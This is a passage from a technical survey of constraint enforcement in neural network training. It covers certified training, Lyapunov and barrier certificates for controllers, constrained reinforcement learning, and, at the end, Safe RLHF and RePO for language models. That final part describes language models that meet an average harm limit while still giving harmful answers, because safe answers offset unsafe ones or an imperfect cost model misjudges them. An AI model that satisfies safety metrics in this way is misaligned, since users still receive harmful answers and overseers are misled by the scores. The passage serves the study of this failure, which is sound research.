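The rules hurt performance more here. Fuzzy logic lowered accuracy on the digits by 13 percentage points, and the rule on slow change raised the drone network's error from 3% of the output's range to between 15% and 18%. The later results for DL2 and Gödel logic suggest caution about figures above 90% that come from a search, since a verifier might confirm far fewer cases.

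### Penalising a whole region

Certified training replaces the loss at chosen points with an upper bound on the loss over a whole region. The bound penalty for power grids did this for simple limits. *ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to logical rules and added a way to tighten the bounds during training.

Their introductory example is a car's neural network that gives an object two scores, "report" and "ignore". If the object is in front of the car and not moving away, "report" must have the higher score. This rule covers a rectangle of speeds and directions, over which interval arithmetic puts the "report" score between −4.25 and 6.25 and the "ignore" score between 0.125 and 7.625. The bound on the violation is therefore 7.625 + 4.25 = 11.875. The true worst case, which is easy to calculate for such a small network, is 6.375.

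Like branch-and-bound, ART splits the rectangle to reduce this excess. Cutting it in half in both directions gives four smaller rectangles, and the largest of their bounds is 9.125. In each round of training, ART adjusts the weights to lower the sum of the bounds and splits the rectangles with the largest bounds. In this example, all the bounds reached zero after 11 rounds, with 76 rectangles.

Once the bound reaches zero, the network obeys the rule at every input in the region. The logic is sound because ART uses the exact maximum for "and" and the exact minimum for "or". Until the bound reaches zero, the rule remains a soft constraint.

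### Results on the collision-avoidance networks

The verifier in *Reluplex* had proved the third rule for all 42 networks it applies to, in just under eight hours. The second rule says that "clear of conflict" must never have the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The verifier found that 35 of 36 networks broke this rule. The engineers later judged these violations acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice.

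Lin and colleagues retrained 36 networks that broke at least one rule and 9 that broke none. The original training data are not public, so the researchers drew 10,000 random inputs and used the original networks' advice as the correct answers. "Agreement" in the table is the share of 5,000 other inputs for which the retrained network gives the same advice as the original.

| Networks | Splitting | Proved safe | Mean agreement | Lowest agreement |
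|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 that broke a rule | Yes | 100% | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| | No | 94.4% | 94.5% | 87.9% |
| 9 that broke none | Yes | 100% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| | No | 88.9% | 94.3% | 86.3% |

With splitting, training took an average of 69 seconds, and every network was proved to satisfy all of its rules. Without splitting, training took 58 seconds, but some proofs failed and agreement was lower. For eight of the networks, Lin and colleagues also tried penalties on 5,000 points sampled from the regions the rules cover, and penalties on counterexamples from a verifier. Both methods failed to enforce the rules in most cases and sometimes reduced agreement considerably.

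The loss of about 4% in agreement is larger than the rules require. The second rule covers about 0.02% of the input domain, or one in 5,000 random inputs, according to the input ranges in *Reluplex*. Nearly all the changed advice must therefore be for inputs outside that region. The nine networks that already obeyed their rules changed just as much, so a likely cause is the retraining itself, which used only 10,000 examples. Agreement also does not measure whether the changes are dangerous.

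A second test shows that the method does not always succeed. A network had to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide, subject to 500 rules that each set a safety margin around one example. The original network satisfied 328 of them with an accuracy of 99.87%. ART reached 481 with an accuracy of 96.83%, after which the results stopped improving. The other 19 rules remained unproved, though the network may satisfy some of them.

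### Which rules each method can express

ART accepts rules whose condition is a box of inputs and whose conclusion is any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs. That covers all ten collision-avoidance rules. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) observes that nine of them concern only the order of the scores. The remaining rule limits a single score.

The format excludes rules that compare the network's outputs at two different inputs, such as the rule that a drone's steering must change slowly. It also excludes conditions in which the limit on one input depends on another input. The drone's original rules had such conditions, because "close to the path" relates the drone's height to its horizontal position. The 2025 framework also excludes these conditions, so Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues replaced them with fixed limits around each example. A penalty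 on sampled points can be used with both kinds of rule.

Verifiers also have limits. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, VNN-LIB, the standard format for stating rules, can refer to only one network at a time and cannot express rules about its hidden units. They also note that a verifier may treat a network as a calculation with real numbers, whereas the deployed software rounds every result. A proof with no margin may therefore not hold for the program that runs on the aircraft.

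## Keeping a controlled system inside a safe set

The aircraft rules in the previous section apply to each piece of advice separately. When a network controls a machine, its output at one step helps determine its input at the next. The machine can therefore start in a state where the network obeys the rule and still fail because it later reaches a state where the network violates the rule.

Suppose a cart moves along a rail from x = −1 to x = 1. At each time step, a controller reads the position x and moves the cart by u(x), so the next position is x + u(x). The rail is the safe set. A set is forward-invariant if every state in it leads to another state in it, so a system that starts inside stays inside. The constraint is therefore

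g(x) = 1 − |x + u(x)| ≥ 0 for every x on the rail.

This condition covers only the next step. But if it holds at every state on the rail, it also covers all later steps, because each of them starts from a state on the rail.

The controller u(x) = −0.1x moves the cart a tenth of the way towards the centre at each step. The next position, 0.9x, is always within ±0.9, which leaves a margin of at least 0.1 at either end of the rail. The rail is therefore forward-invariant, and a penalty sampled at the 21 positions −1, −0.9, …, 1 is zero.

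### One unsafe state between the samples

We now add a narrow bump to the controller, like the earlier one that fell between eleven constraint points. The bump is zero up to x = 0.42, rises to 1 at x = 0.45 and returns to zero at x = 0.48. No constraint point lies inside it, so the penalty stays at zero. But at x = 0.45 the next position is 0.405 + 1 = 1.405, and the cart runs off the rail.

The cart can also start elsewhere and still leave the rail. From the constraint point 0.5, where the margin is 0.55, it moves to 0.45 and then leaves the rail. From the constraint point 0.7, it leaves on the fifth step. Only 1.2% of the positions on the rail lead off it in a single step, but at least 14% do so eventually.

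A test at uniformly random positions would estimate the 1.2%. The formula for clean random tests assumes that inputs in use follow the tested distribution, but here the controller determines which positions the cart visits. Forward invariance also allows no bad states, unlike a limit on average cost, which could allow a few.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

The rail is an unusually simple safe set. For many machines, no controller can make the obvious safe set forward-invariant. Suppose the controller sets a force instead of moving the cart directly, so the state consists of position and velocity, and both must stay between −1 and 1. With a time step of 0.1, a cart at position 1 with velocity 1 will be at 1.1 after the next step, whatever the force. The designer therefore has to find a set that can be made forward-invariant, as well as a controller that keeps the state inside it.

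A Lyapunov function can define such a set. It gives each state a number V(x), similar to an energy, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. The controller must reduce it at every step by at least a fixed fraction κ:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x).

V(x) = x² works for the cart without the bump because it falls by 19% at every step. With the bump, V rises from 0.20 to 1.97 when the cart moves from 0.45 to 1.405.

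If the inequality holds at every state in a chosen region where V is below some threshold ρ, and no step from these states leaves the region, then V stays below ρ and this set of states is forward-invariant. V also shrinks towards zero, so the system approaches the goal. Control engineers call such a set a region of attraction.

A barrier function h proves only that the system stays safe, not that it reaches a goal. It is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. In continuous time, its rate of change must be at least −γ · h, for a positive constant γ. With γ = 1, h can fall by at most 0.2 per second where it equals 0.2, and it can't fall where it equals zero. The system therefore can't cross into the region where h is negative.

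Both arguments rely on an inequality holding at every state the system passes through, so a single exception can break them. A function that satisfies its inequality at a million sampled states is only a candidate certificate until someone proves the inequality for the whole region.

A fixed grid cannot provide that proof for a Lyapunov function, because the margin shrinks to zero at the goal. With κ = 0.1, the cart's margin is 0.09x², which is only 0.000009 at x = 0.01. The covering argument would need points spaced ever more closely towards the goal.

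### Train, search, add and retrain

Counterexample-guided training looks for states that break the inequality and trains on them:

1. Train the controller and the certificate on the current set of states.
2. Search the whole region for a state that breaks the inequality.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the training set and return to the first step.
4. If it finds none, stop.

Stopping is a proof only if the search is exhaustive. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) uses an exhaustive search. It trains one network as the controller and another as the main part of the Lyapunov function, and uses a third, trained beforehand, as a model of the machine. All three have leaky rectified linear units, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. A mixed-integer solver can therefore find the largest violation in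 a box of states or prove that there is none, as in the power grid studies. The solver also returns other counterexamples found along the way.

The state can leave the box in one step even while V decreases, so the box may not be forward-invariant. Dai and colleagues therefore solve another mixed-integer program to find the lowest value of V on the boundary of the box. The states inside the box where V is below that value form the certified region of attraction.

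### How repairing one state can break another

Suppose the cart's next position is (1 + w) · x + b, with w = 0.1 and b = 0. Starting from either end of the rail, the cart overshoots that end by 0.1. The solver reports x = 1 as a counterexample, and training repairs it by lowering b to −0.1. But the cart now moves from x = −1 to −1.2, which doubles the overshoot there. Raising b to 0.1 repairs x = −1 and makes x = 1 worse. Training that always changes b and uses only the latest counterexample can alternate between the two ends forever.

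Keeping both counterexamples in the training set solves this small problem. Their effects on b cancel, but lowering w reduces both violations, and the constraint holds everywhere at w = 0. In a larger network, new violations can appear in many more places, and a few stored states may not represent them all. Chung and Kousik call this the "whack-a-mole" problem and warn that training may never escape it.

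Dai and colleagues compared the growing training set with a second method, which stores no counterexamples. At each step, this method finds the worst violation in the box and changes the weights to reduce it. An update can still move the worst violation to another state, but the solver finds it again before the next update. The table gives average computation times for three systems. A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors, and the 2D version moves only in a vertical plane.

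| System | State variables | Growing set of counterexamples | Reducing the worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | unfinished after 5 days | 65.7 h |

The first method was much faster on the pendulum but never finished on the 3D quadrotor. On the 2D quadrotor, its loss fluctuated wildly, and two of its ten runs timed out after six hours and were left out of the average. Dai and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the stored states and caused large violations elsewhere. They consider the comparison inconclusive, and the 3D result comes from only three runs.

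### What the finished proof covers

The proofs of Dai and colleagues apply to the learned model of the machine. For the 3D quadrotor, the model's mean squared error was about 10⁻⁴, around a hundred times larger than for the other systems, because a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. In simulations with the original equations of motion, V sometimes rose, although it was proved to always fall under the learned model. The quadrotor still reached its goal in every simulation, but the proof does not guarantee this.

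The researchers used the original equations to simulate the 2D quadrotor from 10,000 starting states in a box slightly larger than the verified one. The neural controller brought the drone to a hover from 9,996 of them. A standard linear controller, which ignores the limits on thrust, succeeded from 8,078.

A proof can also have gaps if the verification software does not cover the whole region. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) combined a mixed-integer verifier with faster, approximate checks during training. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) found that the 2023 paper's code had missed some regions when verifying a model of a vertical-takeoff aircraft with six state variables. The corrected code failed on that system.

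### A cheap search followed by one proof

During training, Yang and colleagues search for counterexamples with projected gradient descent instead of a solver, which is fast but can miss violations. After training, they verify the networks formally with α,β-CROWN, which uses the straight-line bounds and branch-and-bound described for power grids. α,β-CROWN can handle smooth equations of motion directly, so they don't need a learned model of the machine.

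Yang and colleagues also changed the condition. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box and then certified the largest set {V < ρ} that fits inside it. The new condition requires V to fall, and the next state to stay in the box, only where V is below ρ. In their example, a point in a square moves a tenth of the way to the centre at each step, and V is its squared distance from the centre. The earlier methods certify only the largest circle inside the square, which covers 79% of the square's area, while the new condition certifies the whole square.

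For the 2D quadrotor, training succeeded only under the new condition, reaching a point where gradient search found no counterexamples. Under the old condition, the search always found some, because V had to fall even at states from which the controller might be unable to recover.

Because of the exemption, a network could satisfy the condition by making V large almost everywhere, which would leave a tiny certified set. The loss therefore includes a term that rewards keeping V below ρ at chosen states. Another term penalises large weights, which reduces the networks' Lipschitz constants and makes verification easier.

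If the proof fails for one value of ρ, the software lowers ρ until the proof succeeds, then searches for the highest value that still works. A violation near the edge of the set therefore shrinks the certified region. A violation close to the goal is more serious, because every useful set contains the point where it occurs. The verifier also needs tighter bounds near the goal, where the margin shrinks to zero, so Yang and colleagues made it more likely to split the region there.

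Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum, 1.1 hours for a quadrotor controlled using its exact state, and 8.9 hours for one controlled using a state estimated from lidar, which measures distances with light. The lidar system has eight dimensions because the estimation errors count as part of its state. Yang and colleagues say that the number of dimensions remains an obstacle to certification.

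### Training on regions instead of states

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes the long verification times to training on individual counterexamples. Such training can remove every violation a search finds but leave the verifier's bounds loose, so the verifier must split the region many times to complete the proof.

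Like ART, their method trains on upper bounds over smaller boxes and splits the boxes that fail. It chooses each split by trying every dimension and keeping the cut that gives the lowest total loss. The loss also includes the worst violation that a gradient search finds in each box, which helps training remove most real counterexamples early.

Repairing one box can still create a violation in another that had passed. Because the bound covers every state in a box, the violation raises that box's bound above zero, and the software can split the box again. Some boxes may remain unproved when training ends, so the guarantee comes from a final run of α,β-CROWN, which starts from the boxes that training produced.

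For the quadrotor that knows its state, verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and the region of attraction was 16 times as large as that of Yang and colleagues. With the lidar sensor, the time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8, and the region was 164 times as large. In eight dimensions, a set about 1.9 times as wide in every direction has 164 times the volume.

### Measuring the overlap with the unsafe set

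Chung and Kousik's penalty acts on the overlap between the reachable set and the unsafe set, rather than on individual states. The reachable set contains every state that can follow a state in the safe set. Computing it exactly requires a way to represent sets with complicated shapes.

A zonotope is the set of points you can reach by adding multiples of fixed vectors to a centre, where each multiplier can be any number from −1 to 1. The rail is a zonotope with centre 0 and one vector of length 1. A hybrid zonotope also has multipliers that can only be −1 or 1, and it can have linear equations that link the multipliers. For example, 0.5z + 2b, with z between −1 and 1 and b equal to −1 or 1, describes two intervals, from −2.5 to −1.5 and from 1.5 to 2.5. Hybrid zonotopes can therefore represent sets with gaps, holes and inward corners.

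The graph of a rectified linear unit consists of two straight pieces, and one two-valued multiplier can select between them. Each unit adds one two-valued multiplier, four continuous multipliers and three equations to the description of the reachable set, so the description grows in proportion to the number of units. A network with 240 units adds 240 two-valued multipliers, 960 continuous multipliers and 720 equations.

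An earlier method, described in *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis* (Chung, Dai and colleagues, 2021), represented the reachable set as a list of convex pieces, one for each on-off pattern of the units. Ten units can give up to 1,024 pieces, and 30 up to about a billion. With ten units, constrained training took about five hours, compared with half a second without the constraint. The network's output avoided the unsafe region, but its mean squared error rose from 0.0039 to 0.0127.

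### The shrink factor

The overlap test shows only whether two sets meet, so it doesn't indicate how training should change the network. Chung and Kousik instead multiply the size of the starting set by a factor r and find the smallest r at which the reachable set touches the unsafe set. If r is 1 or less, the original set leads to a collision. If r is greater than 1, the starting set would have to grow before any of its states became unsafe, so the original set is safe. The training loss is 1 − r.

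For the cart, the starting set is the rail and the unsafe set is everything beyond it. The table compares this loss with a linear penalty sampled at the 21 constraint points.

| Next position | Sampled penalty | r | 1 − r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 0.0095 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.9x | 0 | 1.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.9x plus the bump | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

With the bump, a rail shrunk to 44% of its length already contains a position from which the system leaves the original rail. The sampled penalty does not detect the bump, while the new loss is larger than the first controller's.

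Computing r exactly requires solving a mixed-integer program, and the solution often doesn't change when the weights change slightly. To get a usable gradient for training, Chung and Kousik let the two-valued multipliers take any value between −1 and 1, which gives a linear program, and add a smoothing term. Every five steps, they solve an exact mixed-integer program to check whether the sets still overlap, and they stop training once the sets don't. The guarantee comes from the final exact check, as it does in the work of Yang and colleagues.

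### A controller with three hidden units

Chung and Kousik tested the method on the double integrator described earlier, in which a force changes the velocity and the velocity changes the position. The safe set is a non-convex union of two convex regions. Earlier work had shown that a controller could make each region forward-invariant on its own, so the researchers knew the task was possible. The unsafe set is a much larger square with the safe set cut out.

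The controller has three hidden units and started as a copy of a linear controller that let some states leave the safe set. After 625 training steps and 12.6 seconds, the exact test proved that no state in the set leads to one outside it.

In a separate test, the researchers trained larger networks to map every input in a square to an output outside an unsafe square. They also ran the 2021 method on this task.

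| Hidden units | Hybrid zonotopes, total time (s) | Training steps | 2021 method, total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 25 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 10 | 1,598 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 5 | timed out |
| 60 | 2.8 | 20 | – |
| 120 | 11.0 | 10 | – |
| 240 | 47.9 | 5 | – |

With 240 units, computing the gradient took almost 98% of the training time, while one exact test took 0.3 seconds. For larger networks, the researchers suggest running the test more often so training can stop sooner.

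### How far these results go

Chung and Kousik compared their method only with the 2021 method and with NeuralPARC, their own earlier planning method, so the study has no sampled-penalty baseline. The double integrator has two state variables, so a penalty on a fine grid is computationally feasible. Combined with the same exact test, it might also have produced a forward-invariant controller. The results show that the reachable-set penalty can succeed, but they don't show that a sampled penalty would have failed.

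The scaling test also started from networks already trained to fit a function. It measured how quickly they became safe but not how much accuracy they lost, and the largest network had only 240 units.

Training was very sensitive to its settings. The designer chooses which of the starting set's multipliers to apply r to. In the double-integrator task, applying r to all nine multipliers made the starting set vanish for any r below 1, which gave a poor gradient. Applying it to five worked. Training also failed to find a safe controller with a high learning rate or a simpler optimiser.

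In another example, a car must drift sideways into a parking space without hitting obstacles. The researchers had no equations for the car's motion, so they trained one network to predict its path and another to choose the manoeuvre. They found a safe policy after 80 steps and 13.7 seconds. To allow for errors in the predicted path, they enlarged the obstacles by the largest error they found in sampled manoeuvres.

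That figure is only a sampled maximum. The exact test proves that the predicted path, widened by the sampled error, avoids the obstacles, but the car could still hit one if the error is larger in a manoeuvre that nobody sampled. The method no longer relies on samples to check the policy's constraint, but it still relies on them to estimate the error in the model of the car.

### Limiting the size of a violation

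If training cannot make the safe set forward-invariant, it may still be possible to prove a limit on how far the system can leave it. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, trained controllers for a rectangular robot that must move from one room to another without touching the walls. They divided the robot's positions and orientations into cells. For each cell, interval arithmetic gives a box containing every state the robot can reach in one step, and the loss penalises any part of this box outside the known safe cells.

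The software splits a cell only if its box may reach an unsafe state. One controller needed 6,990 cells, about half as many as a uniform grid of the same fineness. Over 50 rounds of training, the total volume outside the safe cells fell by 84.6%, 54.4% and 30.9% for three controllers, while the data loss rose by 6% to 7%.

None of the three reached zero, so Vlantis and colleagues give an upper limit on the violation and a map of where it could occur, rather than claim that the robot never hits a wall. Some of the remaining volume may come from the loose interval bounds, not the controller. Chung and Kousik's exact test, by contrast, certifies nothing until the overlap is empty. The upper limit from Vlantis and colleagues covers only a single step and doesn't predict where a robot that has already left the covered cells will go next.

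### A penalty with nothing to compete against

In most of the earlier cases, the sampled penalty had to compete with a data loss. Wiedemann and colleagues removed the data loss in a barrier experiment, which they took from the benchmarks of FOSSIL, a tool for producing formal certificates. There is no controller to train, because the equations of motion are fixed:

x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂ + x₁³/3.

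The network is the barrier function h. It must be at least 0.001 on a set of starting states and at most −0.001 on a set of unsafe states, and it must satisfy the barrier inequality with γ = 1 across a rectangle of states. This is stricter than FOSSIL's own configuration, which requires the inequality only near the boundary where h = 0.

At each step, the penalty used 1,000 new points across the rectangle, 400 points in the starting set and 400 in the unsafe set. A small network with a plain linear penalty met all the conditions at the tested points within about 2,000 steps. The penalty was then zero, and the parameters stopped changing. This supports the explanation that constraint drift comes from a conflict with the data loss.

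The slack network, which had outperformed the penalty on the curve-fitting tasks, was harder to use here. With sine units, it succeeded in every run only when each layer had 8, 16 or 32 units. With tanh units, it failed at all nine widths, from 1 to 256 units per layer.

The evidence that the penalty succeeded is a test on sampled points, not a formal proof. Training draws new points across the rectangle at every step, so running 1,000 more steps without updating the network would test it at another million points. If those points were independent and none violated the barrier inequality, we could be 95% confident that the inequality fails on at most 0.0003% of the rectangle. A barrier function with a violation that small is still not a certificate, because the system could cross the boundary there.

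## Limiting average harm in reinforcement learning and language model training

The controllers in the previous section had to stay in a safe set at every step. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, usually uses a weaker constraint that limits only the average harm.

Suppose a robot has to reach targets on a floor with hazardous patches. One attempt, called an episode, lasts 1,000 time steps. The robot earns reward for reaching targets, and each step on a hazard adds 1 to the episode's cost. A network called the policy chooses the movements. The standard formulation, a constrained Markov decision process, asks for the policy with the

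highest expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d.

The limit d might be 25 hazardous steps per episode. The expected cost is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce, with their different floor layouts and starting positions. The margin is therefore d minus the expected cost, a single number for the whole policy instead of a value g(x) for each input.

The most common methods use a Lagrange multiplier, which rises after a batch of episodes with an average cost above d and falls after one with an average below it. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward minus the multiplier times the cost.

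Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example of harm that a limit on average cost can miss. A policy has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. The average is 10, so the multiplier falls, although one episode in ten has four times the permitted cost. A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode would produce the same update to the multiplier.

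### What an average limit of 1% allows

Suppose a language model answers questions from the public. Each answer gets a harm score of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and the average score must not exceed 0.01. Model A is harmless on 99% of prompts and always harmful on the other 1%, so it meets the limit exactly. If that 1% consists of all the questions about medicine doses for children, every parent who asks one gets a harmful answer. Model B has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt, so its average is also 0.01. If the limit of 0.01 applied to the expected score on each prompt, model B would still meet it, but model A would exceed it by 0.99 on every question about children's doses.

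The true average is also unknown during training. A batch of 128 random prompts has a 28% chance of containing none of the prompts that model A fails on, in which case the multiplier falls. A separate test on 1,000 prompts is more reliable, but a model that is harmful on 1.5% of prompts would still have a measured rate of 1% or less about 12% of the time. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm runs during learning meets the limit on expected cost. It adds that this does not guarantee the cost of any single run, and that experiments can only estimate the expected cost from a finite number of runs.

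The prompts can also change after training. If a children's hospital adopts model A and questions about doses rise from 1% to 20% of prompts, the share of harmful answers also rises to 20%. With the same prompts, model B's share stays at 1%. A larger sample would have given a better estimate of the original average but would not have predicted this change.

### How often trained policies meet the average limit

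Researchers test these methods on simulated robots. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a widely used set of tests in which a robot must reach a goal without entering unsafe areas (Gu and colleagues, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Ji, Zhang and colleagues introduced a successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*, in 2023, and it has become the most widely used benchmark of this kind.

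In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a much faster benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method ten times per task, tested each final policy for 128 episodes, and counted a method as safe on a task if its average cost was below 25. All the methods in the table build on or resemble PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | How it handles cost | Tasks within the limit | Tasks with the highest reward within the limit |
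|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 of 24 |
| PPO-Cost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Multiplier with a more responsive update | 79% | 1 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | Penalty weight that rises after violations | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |
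| PPO-Sauté | Gives the policy its remaining cost budget as an input | 25% | 1 |

The plain multiplier met the limit on 23 of 24 tasks, while subtracting the cost directly met it on 12. This supports Ramirez and colleagues' case for multipliers, at least for a constraint on a single average. However, the multiplier earned a low reward, although tuning may explain part of that. On one task, changing a general PPO setting raised the rewards of three methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

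The percentages don't show how the cost varies between episodes. Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint as a limit on expected cost from every starting state, but their test averages cost over episodes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) gives more information by measuring both the share of training episodes over the limit and the average excess in those episodes.

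### The worst tenth of episodes

Tetteh and Fleming measured the variation by running 100 new episodes with each trained policy and averaging the costs of the ten worst. The table shows some of their results on Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, again with a limit of 25. SAC and TRPO are other learning algorithms, and CPO, like FOCOPS, restricts each policy update.

| Task | Method | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
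|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach targets | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Reach targets, harder version | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| Push a block | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |

Most of these policies exceeded the limit even on average. They trained for a million steps, while Tomilin and colleagues trained theirs for 500 million steps on different tasks, which may explain why PPO-Lagrangian did so much worse here. The two that met the limit on average earned little or no reward, and their worst episodes still reached three to six times the limit.

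A natural response is to constrain the worst episodes instead of the average. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter kinds of method on the navigation tasks, including a multiplier that responds to the worst tenth of recent episodes and a network that predicts the worst costs from each state. None brought the cost of the worst tenth within the limit. On the first task, strengthening the penalty pushed the reward towards zero, while the cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

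The results were better for simulated running robots with a speed limit. The researchers' method, which penalises the predicted worst costs, kept the worst tenth within the limit in every run on three of four robots. An ordinary multiplier also succeeded in single runs when they trained it with a lower limit than the one they tested. The lower training limit works like the margin ε in a sampled penalty.

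Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst episodes can be controlled only when the policy can reliably combine safety with a high reward. For one running robot, all 200 test episodes were safe and most earned a high reward. On a button-pressing navigation task, only 7% of episodes were safe. The evidence for this explanation is limited. On each of the four running tasks, at least one method controlled the worst tenth of episodes, though others failed. No method controlled the worst tenth on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the results. Most results also come from three training runs, and each estimate of the worst tenth uses only ten episodes.

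### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier applies the same penalty everywhere. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes a policy too cautious in safe places and leaves it unsafe in dangerous ones. They instead require F(x) ≤ 0 for each state x, where F(x) is the total of future violations when the policy starts from x, with later violations counting for less. This constraint means that no violation ever follows from x.

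There are infinitely many states, so a second network takes the state as input and outputs its multiplier. Earlier versions of this idea were unstable. Raising the multiplier at a dangerous state also raised it at safe states nearby, and when the policy stopped visiting a dangerous region, further training could erase the multipliers learned there. Zhang and colleagues add a quadratic penalty, which responds to a violation immediately, and train the multiplier network towards the target

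max(0, λ(x) + ρ · F(x)).

They report better safety and higher rewards than existing methods. They also prove that the multipliers converge, but the proof assumes that the networks can represent the required functions exactly and that the problem is convex in the policy. Even then, the problem is rarely convex in a neural network's parameters.

This constraint covers every state, but training evaluates it only at states in a record of past experience, using another network's estimate of F. Training therefore applies the constraint to individual states, rather than to an average, only where the robot has been. At an unvisited state, the multiplier depends on how its network generalises.

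### Safe RLHF

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which can conflict when someone asks for dangerous information.

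In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model's output C(x, y) for prompt x and answer y is positive if the answer is harmful and negative if it is safe.

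Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a constraint on every answer, C(x, y) ≤ 0 for all prompts and all answers the model might give. They considered this hard to achieve with reinforcement learning and replaced it with a limit on the average:

average of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0.

Here d is a margin the designer chooses, and training adjusts a single multiplier using a moving average of the cost. Dai and colleagues describe d as a way to control the probability of harmful answers, but d does not bound that probability, because a very negative cost on one answer can offset a positive cost on another.

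"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" applied its method three times to Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. According to the paper's annotators, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness also improved. The paper also tested seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 in place of the Lagrange multiplier. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones gave a worse balance than the multiplier.

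The cost model is a trained network and makes mistakes. The version that Dai and colleagues used to compare their models matched the human safety labels on about 86% of test answers. A language model can therefore keep its average cost below the limit and still give harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe.

### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for the problem with the average. In its example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful.

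Their method, RePO, replaces C with max(0, C), so a safe answer counts as zero no matter how negative its cost is. The average in the example becomes 2.5, and it can reach zero only if the second answer becomes safe. This is the linear sampled penalty from the first section, with prompts and answers as the constraint points.

The two methods respond to the example in opposite ways. Under Safe RLHF, an average of −2.5 lowers the multiplier, which weakens the penalty on the harmful answer. Under RePO, the average of 2.5 raises the penalty weight λ, which never decreases and stops only at a preset cap. RePO also treats the two answers differently in the policy update. It trains the safe answer for helpfulness alone. For the unsafe one, the objective is

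(reward − λ · cost) / (1 + λ),

so a larger λ shifts the emphasis from helpfulness to safety.

Peng and colleagues first tested whether compensation occurs in practice. They chose training prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. By the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with RePO.

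They then compared the trained models on new prompts. The table includes SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other. The average cost and the first safety rate come from the cost model used in training. For the second safety rate, GPT-4 judged answers to prompts that came mostly from other data sets, including malicious instructions and requests for hateful text.

| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
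|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

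Both Safe RLHF models had an average cost far below zero, yet the same cost model classified 9% and 23% of their answers as unsafe. RePO reduced these shares to 4% and 9% without lowering measured helpfulness.

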